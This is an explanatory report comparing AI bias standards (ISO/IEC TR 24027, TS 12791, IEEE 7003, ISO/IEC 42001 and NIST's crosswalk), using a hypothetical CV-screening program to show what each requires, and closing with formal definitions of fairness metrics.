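External validity testing brings in other data to find such indirect bias. Testers might match a system's decisions with census figures for each postcode. Researchers and journalists outside a company can sometimes do the same. As an example of such reporting, ISO/IEC cite a 2016 Bloomberg article titled *Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?*

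A system can have equal error rates across groups and still harm some groups more than others. ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives the example of a system that identifies people before they board an aircraft. A failure to recognise someone may be more distressing if that person belongs to a group that others stereotype as terrorists. Error rates don't measure this distress, so testers can also collect people's accounts of what happened to them.

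These checks can continue once the system is in use.

### Options without duties

ISO/IEC TR 24027 words nearly all of this advice with "can". Even when a system shows signs of unwanted bias after release, the report says only that it "can be retrained or re-engineered". A table of possible treatments lists ending the project as an option. Some of the language is stronger, such as the statement that it is important to make sure labels are correct, but it creates no requirement.

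The cautious wording partly reflects how unsettled the subject was in 2021, when ISO/IEC called bias in AI "an active area of research". The drawback is that a company can truthfully say it consulted TR 24027 when it only read it.

### What TS 12791 adds

SC 42 turned some of this advice into requirements three years later, in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Classification means sorting cases into categories, and regression means predicting a number, so TS 12791 covers a program that scores CVs. It takes its types of bias from TR 24027 but often uses "shall". Among other things, an organisation must:

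- record its requirements for reducing unwanted bias and the conditions in which it expects people to use the system, such as speech recognition for both native and non-native speakers;
- evaluate and document bias in its data sources, including how people collected and labelled the data;
- use test data that represents the people whom the system will affect;
- give reasons for its choice of input features and, where it has identified a risk of unwanted bias, consider whether any are proxies for demographic categories;
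- identify, assess and treat the risks of unwanted bias.

TS 12791 also requires a company that produces an AI system to give buyers information about anything in the system that could affect unwanted bias, within the limits of the law. If the company withholds any of this information, it must disclose how much and justify withholding it. TR 24027 only suggests that buyers might add terms on bias to their contracts.

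The requirements on acceptance criteria come closest to the kind of procedure that SP 1270 lacks. An organisation must set testable criteria for the system's accuracy before evaluating it, and must justify them. ISO/IEC let the organisation choose the numbers, but it cannot conform if it waits for the results and then picks a limit that the system meets.

TS 12791 does not require equal accuracy for every group. Where accuracy differs, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. An employer could therefore keep a CV program that makes more mistakes about carers, if the program met the employer's own criteria and the employer disclosed and explained the difference. The accuracy figures also depend on the labels, so a program that copied past decisions, as GRADE did, could score well even if those decisions were prejudiced. ISO/IEC partly address this by requiring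 organisations, where appropriate, to consider the unintended effects of proxy labels. But a team can meet this requirement without changing the system.

National standards bodies approved the final draft by 28 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions (Filip, 2024, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*). SC 42 had extended its schedule to work on the text with the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They then adopted the specification provisionally for an initial three years, and planned to ask their members after two years, in late 2026, whether it could become a European Standard (CEN/CENELEC, 2024).

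### Is a new version of TR 24027 coming?

In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects showed TR 24027 and TS 12791 as published, with no revision of either under way, although SC 42 was revising several other AI documents.

SC 42 is instead adding documents on particular uses of AI. One is ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare*, an early draft for hospitals and other health services that buy and use AI systems. It does not cover how developers build those systems. In Europe, a separate draft standard with requirements on bias came out in November 2026. The German standards body, DIN, lists it as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026).

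The guidance for systems that generate text is incomplete. TR 24027 discusses bias in language data, but most of its measurement methods are for classification, and TS 12791 does not apply to text generation. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) mentions bias in language processing only as a possible amendment or new project within about three years. An employer who uses AI to write references for departing staff can use the advice on data and labels, but neither TR 24027 nor TS 12791 provides an agreed way to test the references for bias.

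## IEEE 7003: every decision about bias must be recorded and justified

IEEE 7003 requires developers to record what they decided about bias and why, so it is harder to claim to follow it without doing so than it is with ISO/IEC TR 24027. IEEE provides the standard free through its GET Program, so a customer or regulator who sees such a record can check it against the text.

### Some bias is necessary

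IEEE 7003's working group gave up the idea of eliminating bias and tried instead to help organisations use it intentionally. Christopher Clifton, the group's vice-chair, told IEEE that a system with no bias would make random decisions, like flipping a coin. It could also treat everyone the same, as in TR 24027's example of rejecting every candidate, but an employer would have no use for either system.

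Whether a bias is wanted depends on what the system is for. Clare James, another member of the group, gives the example of an app that helps women manage their health, which should be biased towards women. The same bias would be a fault in an app that gives medical advice to everyone.

Creators therefore have to state which differences in treatment they want and give their reasons. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018), an early account of the project, calls a bias "unjustified" if nobody gives an operational reason for it and "inappropriate" if it is legally or morally unacceptable in the society where people use the system. The employer with the CV program could give an operational reason for rewarding unbroken service, such as the cost of replacing staff who leave. But the bias would still be inappropriate if it mainly excluded women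 and the law or public opinion condemned that. The published standard uses the broader word "unwanted".

IEEE 7003 attributes bias to developers, the system itself and its users. Developers introduce bias when they choose what the system should optimise. For example, a program that assigns work might maximise output and ignore the workers' health. The system itself is biased if it works less well for some groups, as some facial recognition systems do. Users add bias when they accept an unchecked answer because it matches what they already believe.

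### Six clauses and one bias profile

Clauses 4 to 9 contain the process that creators follow. This is roughly what each would involve for the CV program:

| Clause | Subject | Work on the CV program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Requirements | Decide what the program is for and which bias is acceptable |
| 5 | Bias profile | Set up the record of decisions and findings, and keep it current |
| 6 | Stakeholders | Identify recruiters, applicants and others with an interest |
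| 7 | Data | Find out whose careers the training records represent |
| 8 | Risk and impact | Work out who could lose a job offer, and how likely that is |
| 9 | Evaluation | Test the program before release and monitor it afterwards |

Creators repeat this work throughout the system's life and update the bias profile each time. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the process as running from initial design to decommissioning. IEEE recommends repeating it at regular intervals, especially while the system is in operation, because its users and the ways they use it change. Moving a system into a new setting is another reason to repeat the process.

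In IEEE's notes for August 2022, members of the working group warned that a team might return to the evaluation section without repeating the earlier ones, and so introduce new bias. For example, a team that retests the CV program every year could miss that the company has started using it for a different kind of job.

Koene and colleagues illustrate how a team might use the standard with the example of an online retailer developing a system to recommend products. The retailer first considers who its customers are and whether any of them need special attention, such as people with visual impairments. When it puts together test data, it checks that every customer group is sufficiently represented. Throughout, it records which criteria the system uses and why these are relevant and acceptable, so that it can give its reasons if a customer, competitor or regulator later challenges the recommendations.

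The bias profile brings together the system's purpose, the people it affects, the origins and gaps of the data, the risks, the test results and the reasons for each decision. According to the working group's IEEE page, the profile is central to the standard. A team can use the profile to decide whether to correct a system or stop using it.

Creators also keep old versions of the profile. Suppose the CV team approves the reward for unbroken service in March to reduce staff turnover. In September, tests show the program rejects too many carers, and the team removes the reward. If the team overwrote the March entry, the profile would show only the second, better decision. With both versions, an auditor can see how long the program ran with the reward, who approved it and what they knew at the time. A new developer can also see why the team removed the reward and avoid putting it back.

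This record differs from the "Data Bias Profile" that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes, which uses measurements to document the biases in a dataset. Those measurements could go into IEEE's bias profile, but they would not explain why a team chose the dataset or accepted its faults.

The profile is reliable only if the people who write it are honest, since a team could make a decision for convenience and invent a principled reason afterwards. Keeping dated versions makes this harder, but not impossible.

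### Clause 4: deciding what is acceptable

Under Clause 4, creators write a values statement explaining what they want the system to achieve and which values guided them. According to IEEE's minutes for January 2022, the working group wanted this part of the draft to clarify how an organisation's values shape its system's intended use. An employer might write that it wants people who will do the job well and that it values loyal staff. Writing this down could help the team notice that unbroken service is at best an indirect measure of job performance or loyalty.

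Creators also set boundaries of acceptability, meaning the bias they are prepared to accept. The January 2022 draft required them to recognise that an unbiased system is impossible. Members asked whether the boundaries should be thresholds that an organisation defines and must then respect. The published standard contains no thresholds, so creators have to decide where the boundaries lie.

The employer could choose between quite different boundaries. One is that the program must never reject an applicant solely because of a career gap. A tester could check this by removing the gap from a rejected CV, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the program again. Another is that the rejection rate for suitable carers may be at most five percentage points higher than for other suitable applicants. To check this, the tester would need to know which applicants are carers and which are suitable, and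 the employer may not have that information.

Clause 4 also provides for outside advocates, who can speak for people with no say in the design. An organisation for carers might point out that many applicants hide a career gap by listing only the years of each job, so the program may misread their CVs. It might also object that a boundary of five percentage points is too wide. An employer setting the boundary alone would have an interest in choosing one the program already met. Clauses 6 and 8 deal more fully with the people a system affects.

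The standard also has guidelines on deciding and communicating where a system is suitable for use. For example, if the team has tested the CV program only on applications for office jobs, it should tell this to a hospital that wants to use the program to hire nurses.

### Clause 7: whom does the data represent?

Clause 7 begins with data provenance, meaning where the data came from and how it reached its present form. The CV team would record that its "successful employees" are people whom managers promoted. Anyone reading the profile could then see that the training data reflects the managers' preferences as well as the employees' abilities.

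Creators next search for proxies. They cannot expect to remove them all, because every input is likely to correlate to some degree with a protected attribute, as IEEE (2022) notes in its criteria for certifying AI products. Creators have to decide which correlations matter and explain why they kept the inputs involved.

The team then maps the data to stakeholders, checking whether it represents the people the system will affect. Suppose 15% of job applicants have taken a long career break, but only 4% of the employees in the training records have. The team would record this imbalance, its likely effect and what the team plans to do about it. It might also find that the records contain nobody from some group of applicants, such as people who use a screen reader.

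An imbalance can be deliberate. In IEEE's minutes for July 2022, members noted that a team may overrepresent some groups in its training data but match the population in its evaluation data. For the CV program, the team might raise the share of people with career breaks to 30% in the training data, so that the model has enough examples to learn from, and use the true figure of 15% in the test data. If the team didn't record this choice, a later developer could mistake the 30% for an error or reuse the training data for testing in the belief that it matches the population.

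Creators repeat the mapping after retraining because the system's own decisions may have changed its data. If the program has favoured unbroken service for a year, few of that year's recruits will have taken long breaks. Suppose only 2% have. Retraining the program on those recruits would cut the share of people with long breaks in its data from 4%, which was already too small, to 2%, but the original mapping would still show 4%.

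### Clause 9.2: testing and interpreting the results

Clause 9.2 covers evaluation before a system goes into use, and Clause 9.3 covers evaluation afterwards. The team first chooses test scenarios. For the CV program, one scenario could use pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap. Another could use a realistic set of applications, including some from people returning to work after ten years.

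The team must also choose metrics and justify them. The August 2022 notes describe a draft that gave guidance on choosing metrics but did not require particular ones, so people can disagree about which to use. The employer could compare the share of carers who get an interview with the share of other applicants who do, or make the same comparison among suitable applicants only. The second metric seems fairer to the employer, but somebody first has to judge who is suitable, and that judgement may be biased.

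Rules for interpreting the results matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose that in a test the program rejects 5 of 20 suitable carers (25%) but only 10% of other suitable applicants. If carers really had the same 10% risk, the program would still reject at least 5 of 20 about 4% of the time. A team that wants to release the program could dismiss the result as bad luck, and a critic could call it proof of discrimination. The team could settle the matter with a rule written before the test, for instance one that requires a larger test whenever the gap exceeds five percentage points.

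Under Clause 9.2, the team also checks whether its attempts to reduce bias have added new bias. If it replaces unbroken service with recent qualifications, carers may do better but older applicants may do worse. The team would miss this if it tested results only for the group it set out to help.

The review of the user interface deals with bias that arises after the program has produced its scores. A screen that highlights career gaps in red would encourage recruiters to treat them as warnings, even if the program ignores gaps when scoring. IEEE 7003 also suggests ways to manage users' expectations so that they do not, for instance, mistake correlation for causation. A recruiter may take a low score to mean that an applicant will leave within a year, when it means only that past employees with similar CVs left more often.

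Evaluators can also be biased. Working group members raised this in August 2022 and suggested that the evaluation section might open with a statement on keeping the process as unbiased as possible. Such a statement would do little by itself, but an outsider can at least check the scenarios and metrics in the bias profile for omissions.

### What creators have to work out for themselves

IEEE 7003 does not specify how to mitigate bias, how much of it to tolerate, how to track it or how to certify a system, on the grounds that what makes a bias unwanted depends on the context. Early in the project, Koene and colleagues expected to list broad classes of solutions and link to current research, because the best solution would vary and the research was developing quickly.

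This leaves open even what form a boundary must take. An employer could write that its program must not put carers at an "unreasonable disadvantage" and decide after the test what was unreasonable. The rule in TS 12791 about setting criteria before a test would prevent this, but it covers only accuracy.

As with SP 1270, two employers could reach opposite decisions about unbroken service, but under IEEE 7003 both would have a written reason that others could examine. James expects some companies to find the process "challenging to their self-image", since they will have to look closely at whether they really serve people. That seems plausible, but a company can also record what it finds without changing anything.

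### How the aim changed after 2017

The project originally had the more ambitious aim of helping users "address and eliminate issues of negative bias". The AI Standards Hub dates this scope to February 2017. A year later, Koene and colleagues had replaced "negative" with "unintended, unjustified and inappropriate", but still wrote of eliminating such bias. They expected IEEE to publish the standard within about three years of the proposal.

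They also planned a taxonomy of bias, and sections on law, psychology and culture to help designers go beyond a "tick-box" exercise. An annex would describe real cases, such as Tay, a chatbot that people corrupted with offensive messages, and a beauty contest algorithm that appeared to favour lighter skin.

By January 2022, the group had replaced the taxonomy with definitions and a section on the causes of bias. It considered using hiring and credit as examples throughout the standard, but according to IEEE's minutes, members were still discussing in October 2022 whether to leave such examples for a later project. They also noticed that the draft, more than five years after work began, did not yet deal with the rights of disabled people.

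The official scope no longer matched what the group was writing. In IEEE's minutes for September 2022, members objected that the scope included specific methodologies, which they had been avoiding, and certification, "which we are not doing". The scope also covered only the creation of a system, while the draft now covered its whole life cycle. The group voted to amend the scope and, according to IEEE's minutes for November 2022, approved the changes. It chose not to define bias in the new scope, to avoid restricting how people could use the standard. IEEE approved the project's new authorisation in September 2023.

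An earlier statement of purpose in StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry said that "certification under this standard" would let creators show that they had avoided "unjustified differential impact on users". IEEE's final version drops that promise, though it keeps the phrase "certification-oriented", and the aim is now to avoid "unwanted" impact on "stakeholders". The change from "users" to "stakeholders" matters for the CV program because its users are recruiters, while the people it could harm are applicants. IEEE also dropped "benchmarking procedures", which the original scope listed as a possible element.

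The working group was not very representative at first. It had 78 members in early 2018, and 26 of the 39 who gave their location were in North America or Western Europe. Koene and colleagues acknowledged this bias but had not yet resolved it. IEEE later reported that the group had become balanced by geography and gender, and across academia, industry and civil society.

Far fewer people took part in some of the detailed work. Two of the meetings in the summer of 2022 lacked a quorum, and mostly the same three people had been writing the section on evaluation. Small teams often draft standards, and others reviewed this one before IEEE approved it. Still, the low participation is a reason for caution when a company presents the standard as the agreed view of the whole field.

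### Evidence of use since 2025

The law firm DLA Piper published a note on IEEE 7003 on 6 February 2025, less than two weeks after the standard came out, and offered to help clients set up a bias profile. The firm suggested that this work could also help companies comply with new AI laws.

Researchers have also begun to cite IEEE 7003. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a review of algorithmic bias, lists it among its references, as does *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is meant for people who audit AI systems. But a citation does not show that anyone has followed the standard. Better evidence would be a completed bias profile from a real system, ideally with test results from before and after, and neither work is a report of that kind.

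### CertifAIEd: a separate scheme with a pass mark

Companies that want a certificate can seek one through CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification programme for AI products. Koene, who also worked on IEEE 7003, chaired the group that wrote the programme's bias criteria, and Gerlinde Weger, who now chairs the IEEE 7003 working group, was a member. But IEEE states that the criteria are "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD".

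An assessment starts with the product's risk. The greater the possible harm, the more requirements apply, and a product that could endanger people's health, safety or welfare has to meet all of them. Assessors then examine the evidence and typically give a score from 1 to 5. A 3 is usually enough to pass, although some high-risk elements may need a higher score.

The criteria cover six things that help to control bias:

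- the organisation's governance and capabilities;
- a clear account of what the system does;
- an understanding of the setting and the people affected;
- a justification for any use of protected attributes;
- monitoring throughout the system's life;
- the ability to correct bias when it appears.

They also cover one obstacle, a lack of openness about how the organisation makes decisions.

Some of the requirements are concrete. An organisation must define an acceptable level of performance and provide test results showing that the system reaches it. It must not move a system to a new setting without adjusting and retesting it there. If the system uses a protected attribute such as sex, the organisation must explain why, show that it considered alternatives and describe what would happen without the attribute. For the CV program, assessors might ask for test logs and for proof that applicants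 can give feedback in their own language.

The score measures how well the evidence meets these requirements. The criteria do not set a maximum difference between groups, so a certified CV program could still reject more carers than other applicants. In CertifAIEd, "maintaining bias profile" refers to an organisation's ability to correct bias through risk management and design changes, whereas in IEEE 7003 the bias profile is the record itself.

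In 2022 the working group considered how closely to align the standard with the certification. IEEE's notes for June 2022 suggest presenting the standard as something that would help a company obtain the certificate but not guarantee it. That is reasonable, since a team with a complete bias profile would already have much of the documentation that assessors want. However, the certification criteria date from 2022, and IEEE warned in them that the certification could fall behind current practice without regular updates.

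## ISO/IEC 42001: bias is one risk for a management system to control

ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior managers to assign responsibilities, decide which risks are acceptable and review the results. Bias goes through the same process as security, safety and any other AI risk. Assigning responsibilities matters because a company may learn from a bias profile that its CV program rejects too many carers, yet have nobody whose job is to act on it. Recruiters may assume that the developers tested the program for bias, while the developers assume that the personnel department checked the records they used.

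### Giving someone the job

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. An organisation must study its circumstances and the purposes of its AI systems (Clause 4), secure its leaders' commitment (5), plan (6), provide people and other resources (7), carry out its plans (8), evaluate the results (9) and correct what went wrong (10). ISO (2023) calls this cycle Plan-Do-Check-Act.

Top management must set an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out and assign responsibilities. Someone must report to top management on how well the management system is performing. The organisation must also work out what skills people need if their work affects its AI, and keep evidence that they have those skills. The employer with the CV program might decide that its developers need training in discrimination law, and would then record who had taken it.

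Top management must review the management system at planned intervals, and each review must cover what happened to the actions agreed at earlier ones. If managers decided in March to correct the program's treatment of carers, they would have to discuss at the next review whether anyone had done it.

The employer would still be responsible if it bought the program from a supplier. Clause 8 requires an organisation to control outside products and services that are relevant to its management system. Under the guidance on suppliers, the organisation should also demand corrections if a supplier's system affects people in ways that conflict with the organisation's approach to responsible AI.

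A management system is a reasonable way to deal with bias that everyone leaves to someone else, although ISO/IEC 42001 offers no evidence that organisations with such a system produce less biased AI. The standard also doesn't require anyone to be responsible for bias in particular. Its guidance on roles lists twelve areas that may need someone in charge, including security, safety, privacy and data quality, but not fairness. SP 1270, by contrast, recommends naming a person or team to manage bias.

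### One bias risk, step by step

Suppose the employer worries that the CV program will reject suitable applicants because they stopped work to care for someone. ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no scoring method, so the scores below are only an illustration.

The employer first sets risk criteria, which Clause 6.1.1 requires for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It decides to score each risk from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, multiply the two scores, and treat any result of 10 or more as unacceptable. The employer could choose a different limit. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

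Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, requires the employer to consider the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and, where applicable, how likely they are. Applicants could lose jobs they deserved, the employer could lose good staff or face a lawsuit, and fewer carers might return to work. The employer rates the severity as 4. It also rates the likelihood as 4, because the training records contain too few people with long career breaks. Multiplying the two gives 16, so the risk needs treatment.

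The assessment process must be able to produce consistent and comparable results when repeated. The employer therefore needs to define what a severity of 4 means. Otherwise another assessor might rate the same harm as 2, which would give a total of 8 and make the risk acceptable.

Under Clause 6.1.3, the employer chooses how to treat the risk. It could abandon the program, but it decides to remove the reward for unbroken service and add more records of people with career breaks. It then works out which controls it needs and compares them with the 38 in Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It might notice, for example, that applicants have no way to report an unfair rejection. Annex A has no control that limits the difference between groups, so the employer has to write its own if it wants one.

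The employer records these choices in the statement of applicability, part of which might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Employer's justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.4 Quality of data | Included | The training records contain too few people with career breaks |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants may notice unfair rejections before the employer does |
| A.10.4 Customers | Excluded | The employer does not supply the program to anyone else |
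| Employer's own control: maximum gap in rejection rates | Included | Annex A does not limit differences between groups |

The employer also draws up a treatment plan and estimates that the planned changes will reduce the likelihood from 4 to 2, which leaves a score of 8. "Designated management" must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. This is useful because a manager has to agree that the program may still reject some carers unfairly. But that manager could be the head of recruitment, who wanted the program. Clause 6.1.3 does not require anyone outside the project to question the decision, whereas the "effective challenge" in SP 1270 would.

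Finally, Clause 8 requires the employer to carry out the plan and check that it works. If the program still rejects too many carers, the employer must review the treatment and update the plan. The employer must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes, such as when it starts using the program for a new kind of job.

If the employer had chosen a limit of 20 instead of 10 at the start, the original score of 16 would have been acceptable. Management could then have approved the program unchanged, and the employer could still have conformed to the standard.

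### Risks to whom?

The risk assessment has to identify risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. If the employer's only objective is to fill vacancies in half the time, a program that quickly rejects carers may seem to be working well.

JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, makes the main criticism of this approach. According to the brief, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, which is fundamentally different from dealing with risks to individuals. The European standards bodies nonetheless adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without modification in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

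The criticism is only partly fair. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and society, even if its objectives do not mention them, and to take account of a separate impact assessment. But the organisation then judges those consequences against criteria it wrote itself.

An organisation can give bias more weight by making fairness one of its objectives. Under Clause 6.2, it must then monitor the objective and, if practicable, make it measurable. It must also decide who is responsible, when they will finish and how to evaluate the results. The guidance in Annex B uses fairness as an example of an objective that should influence every stage of development, from the system's requirements to its testing. An organisation might, for instance, require its developers to use a particular tool to test for unwanted bias.

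Setting the objective is voluntary, but internal audits have to check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements as well as those of the standard. If the employer makes a bias test part of its management system and then does not carry it out, an auditor can find the employer at fault.

### Where the standard mentions bias and fairness

Neither "bias" nor "fairness" appears in Clauses 4 to 10 or in the list of controls in Annex A. The standard defines 26 terms of its own, and these two are not among them. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, which has the same text, references to bias, fairness or unfairness appear only in these places:

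| Place | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Fairness as one of several concerns for management processes | Explanation |
| B.4.3 Data resources | Documenting known or potential bias in the data | Guidance to consider |
| B.5.4 Impact on individuals | Fairness as a possible area of impact | Guidance to consider |
| B.5.5 Impact on society | Misinformation that leads to bias, bias in criminal justice, and AI that reinforces historical biases | Guidance to consider |
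| B.6.1.2 Development objectives | Fairness as an example of an objective, and tests for unwanted bias | Guidance to consider |
| B.7.3 Acquisition of data | Known or potential biases relating to the people in the data | Guidance to consider |
| B.7.4 Quality of data | The effect of bias on performance and fairness | Guidance to consider |
| B.8.3 External reporting | Letting people outside the organisation report unfairness | Guidance to consider |
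| B.9.3 Objectives for use | Fairness as a possible objective | Guidance to consider |
| C.2.5 Fairness | Fairness as a possible objective | Informative |
| C.3.3 Level of automation | Automation as a source of risk to fairness | Informative |
| Bibliography | The title of ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Reference |

The fairness objective in Annex C is a single sentence, which warns that inappropriate use of AI for automated decisions can be unfair to particular people or groups but gives no instruction. Annex C lists possible objectives, and each organisation decides which are relevant.

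Some of the guidance in Annex B concerns bias without using the word. For example, an organisation can compare its training data with the population it will use the system on, or record which demographic groups the system is suitable for. It can also include people from particular demographic groups in the development team if the design requires it. For the CV program, someone who has returned to work after caring for a relative might help decide what the training records should contain.

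### The data controls

Annex A has five controls specifically on data, A.7.2 to A.7.6. They require an organisation that adopts them to:

- define, document and carry out processes for managing the data it uses in development;
- record how it acquired and selected its data;
- set requirements for data quality and make sure the data meets them;
- define a process for recording where the data came from and what happened to it;
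- document its methods for preparing data and its criteria for choosing them.

These controls can reveal bias even though none mentions it. For example, documenting the preparation methods could show that someone entered "unemployed" for every blank year in the employment records, which would make a carer look like a person who could not find work.

The control on data quality, A.7.4, matters most for bias, but its effect depends on what the organisation means by quality. ISO/IEC define data quality as data meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. The employer could require its records to be complete, accurate and less than five years old. Records that include too few people with long career breaks could meet all three requirements. To catch the imbalance, the employer would need a further requirement, for instance that people with long career breaks make up at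 least as large a share of the training data as they do of applicants.

The guidance in B.7.4 fills part of this gap and is the standard's most direct advice on bias. Under it, an organisation should consider how bias affects the system's performance and fairness, then adjust the data and the model until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case". B.7.4 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027 for more on the forms of bias in data. B.7.4 does not provide a fairness metric or specify who should decide what is acceptable, so the employer could make that decision without asking any carers.

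Annex A states each control with "shall", and Annex B repeats it with "should". Only the control on data preparation uses "shall" in both, which looks like a drafting error. An organisation that adopts a control has to follow the wording in Annex A.

### What an organisation can leave out

An organisation must meet the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 to claim conformance, although its role can affect how far some of them apply. For example, a company that only uses an AI system may have less to do than the company that developed it. The standard lets an organisation omit much of its other content, and how much the organisation must document depends on what it omits.

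The employer could exclude the personnel department, and with it the CV program, from the scope of its management system. It must first consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, which include anyone affected by its decisions, such as job applicants. Clause 4.3 requires the employer to document the scope, but not the reasons for it.

An organisation that leaves out an Annex A control must justify the omission in writing. Acceptable reasons include that a risk assessment found the control unnecessary or that no law or contract requires it. The organisation can exclude a control for all its AI systems or only for some. The employer might exclude A.7.3, on acquiring data, because it uses only its own personnel records. It would then also exclude the guidance on recording known biases in newly acquired data.

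An organisation must consider the guidance in Annex B on the controls it uses, but the annex states that organisations "do not have to document or justify" which parts they follow. The employer could therefore adopt the control on data quality, consider the advice on bias and decide against it. Its statement of applicability would list the control as included but would not show that the employer had rejected the advice.

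Once an organisation has identified bias as a risk, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to document the risk and to reflect both the risk and the controls that deal with it in the statement of applicability. An organisation that looks carefully for bias therefore has more to document and justify than one that barely looks. This difference is smaller under IEEE 7003, which requires a team to record which biases it considers acceptable even if it has found no problem.

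### NIST's crosswalk: fairness testing has no close match

NIST's website has a crosswalk, a table that matches each part of the AI Risk Management Framework with parts of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that has done the work for one can use the table to see what it might reuse for the other. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider and warns that inclusion on the page does not mean that either document fully covers the other.

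Measure 2.11 in NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The crosswalk on NIST's site matches this only with B.5.4 and B.5.5 in ISO/IEC 42001, which concern the impact of AI systems on individuals and on society. The crosswalk uses these Annex B numbers for both the guidance and the corresponding controls in Annex A. An organisation that adopts these controls must assess and document potential impacts, but the controls do not require it to test whether the system treats groups differently.

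For safety, the crosswalk instead matches NIST's measure on evaluating risks with the controls on testing a system, monitoring it in operation and keeping event logs. By this reading, an organisation can use its ISO/IEC 42001 test results as evidence on safety, but for fairness it may have only a description of possible harms. The employer could write that the CV program might disadvantage carers without calculating how many it rejects, although it would have to do that calculation to follow Measure 2.11.

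The crosswalk's entry for fairness probably understates what ISO/IEC 42001 offers. It leaves out B.7.4, on bias and data quality, and B.6.1.2, which mentions tests for unwanted bias. It also omits B.6.2.4, on testing, which would apply if an organisation had made fairness an objective. However, none of the three requires a fairness test.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the crosswalk. Microsoft based it on the final draft of the standard, and a workshop agenda for 28 September 2023 lists a presentation of it (INCITS/NIST, 2023), more than two months before ISO/IEC published the standard. It also contains mistakes, such as giving the control on AI policy the title "Customers" in one entry. Dhiman warns that crosswalks of this kind are incomplete and sometimes misleading, partly because they match documents that govern different things.

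### Does ISO/IEC 42001 "mandate" unbiased AI?

Some companies that sell compliance services describe the standard as much stricter on bias than it is. ISMS.online's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Explained* claims that the standard "mandates" the development of AI systems "with a focus on fairness and without bias". The page cites C.2.5, but that one-sentence warning is in an informative annex and imposes no requirement. Nothing elsewhere in the standard requires an organisation to produce an unbiased system.

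Intertek Inform, which sells standards, makes the milder claim that ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess datasets and use controls to minimise bias. This is closer to the text, since an organisation must assess its AI risks and will often adopt the standard's controls on data. But the organisation sets its own requirements for the data, and it can accept a risk of bias without minimising it.

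ISO may have contributed to the confusion. An ISO help page lists "avoidance of bias" among the core components of the standard, under ethical principles. ISO's main page more accurately describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

Independent descriptions also support the narrower reading. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) concludes that the standard does not directly address fairness but gives organisations a framework for setting up processes to deal with bias. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI that controls physical equipment, similarly distinguishes checking an organisation's management system from evaluating the AI system itself.

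A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks within the stated scope. A buyer who wants to know about bias in a CV program could ask the seller for the statement of applicability, the risk criteria and any results from fairness tests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the seller to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but doesn't require it to share the risk criteria or test results with them.

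## Choosing a metric and deciding how much difference to accept

A team that tests an AI system for bias has to choose a fairness metric, a number that compares the system's decisions or errors across groups. It also has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference between groups it will accept. For example, the employer with the CV program might accept a rejection rate for suitable women that is at most three percentage points above the rate for suitable men.

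ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives formulas for four metrics and suggests that a team justify its metrics and fix its tolerance, called "delta", before testing. IEEE 7003 requires creators to justify the metrics they choose. NIST SP 1270 warns against relying on metrics alone, because fairness "cannot be reduced to a concise mathematical definition". ISO/IEC 42001 names no metric, and none of the four documents sets a tolerance.

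### Four ways to compare groups

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Let Y = 1 stand for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the application, and A is the applicant's group. Then P(Ŷ=1 | A=m) is the share of group m that the model approves. Each metric in TR 24027 requires some share of this kind to be equal in any two groups, m and n.

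Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, whether or not the applicants would repay:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=n)

Equality of opportunity, or equal opportunity, looks only at applicants who would repay. The share of them that the model approves is the true positive rate, and it must be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=n)

Predictive equality makes the same comparison among applicants who would not repay. The share of them that the model approves by mistake is the false positive rate:

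P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=n)

Equalized odds requires both of these rates to be equal:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=n), for y = 0 and y = 1

These definitions are easy to confuse. Equalized odds adds to equal opportunity a condition about the people who will default. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), also uses a loan example, but it describes the added condition as people who will repay having the same chance in each group of being wrongly predicted to default. Equal opportunity already guarantees this, because a model that correctly approves 95% of good applicants in each group must wrongly reject 5% in each.

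The word "positive" can also mislead. A false positive in lending is a loan to someone who will not repay, so the lender bears much of the loss. In fraud detection, a positive usually means that someone is suspected of fraud, so a false positive harms an innocent person. A team therefore has to define a positive result before it can tell whom each metric protects.

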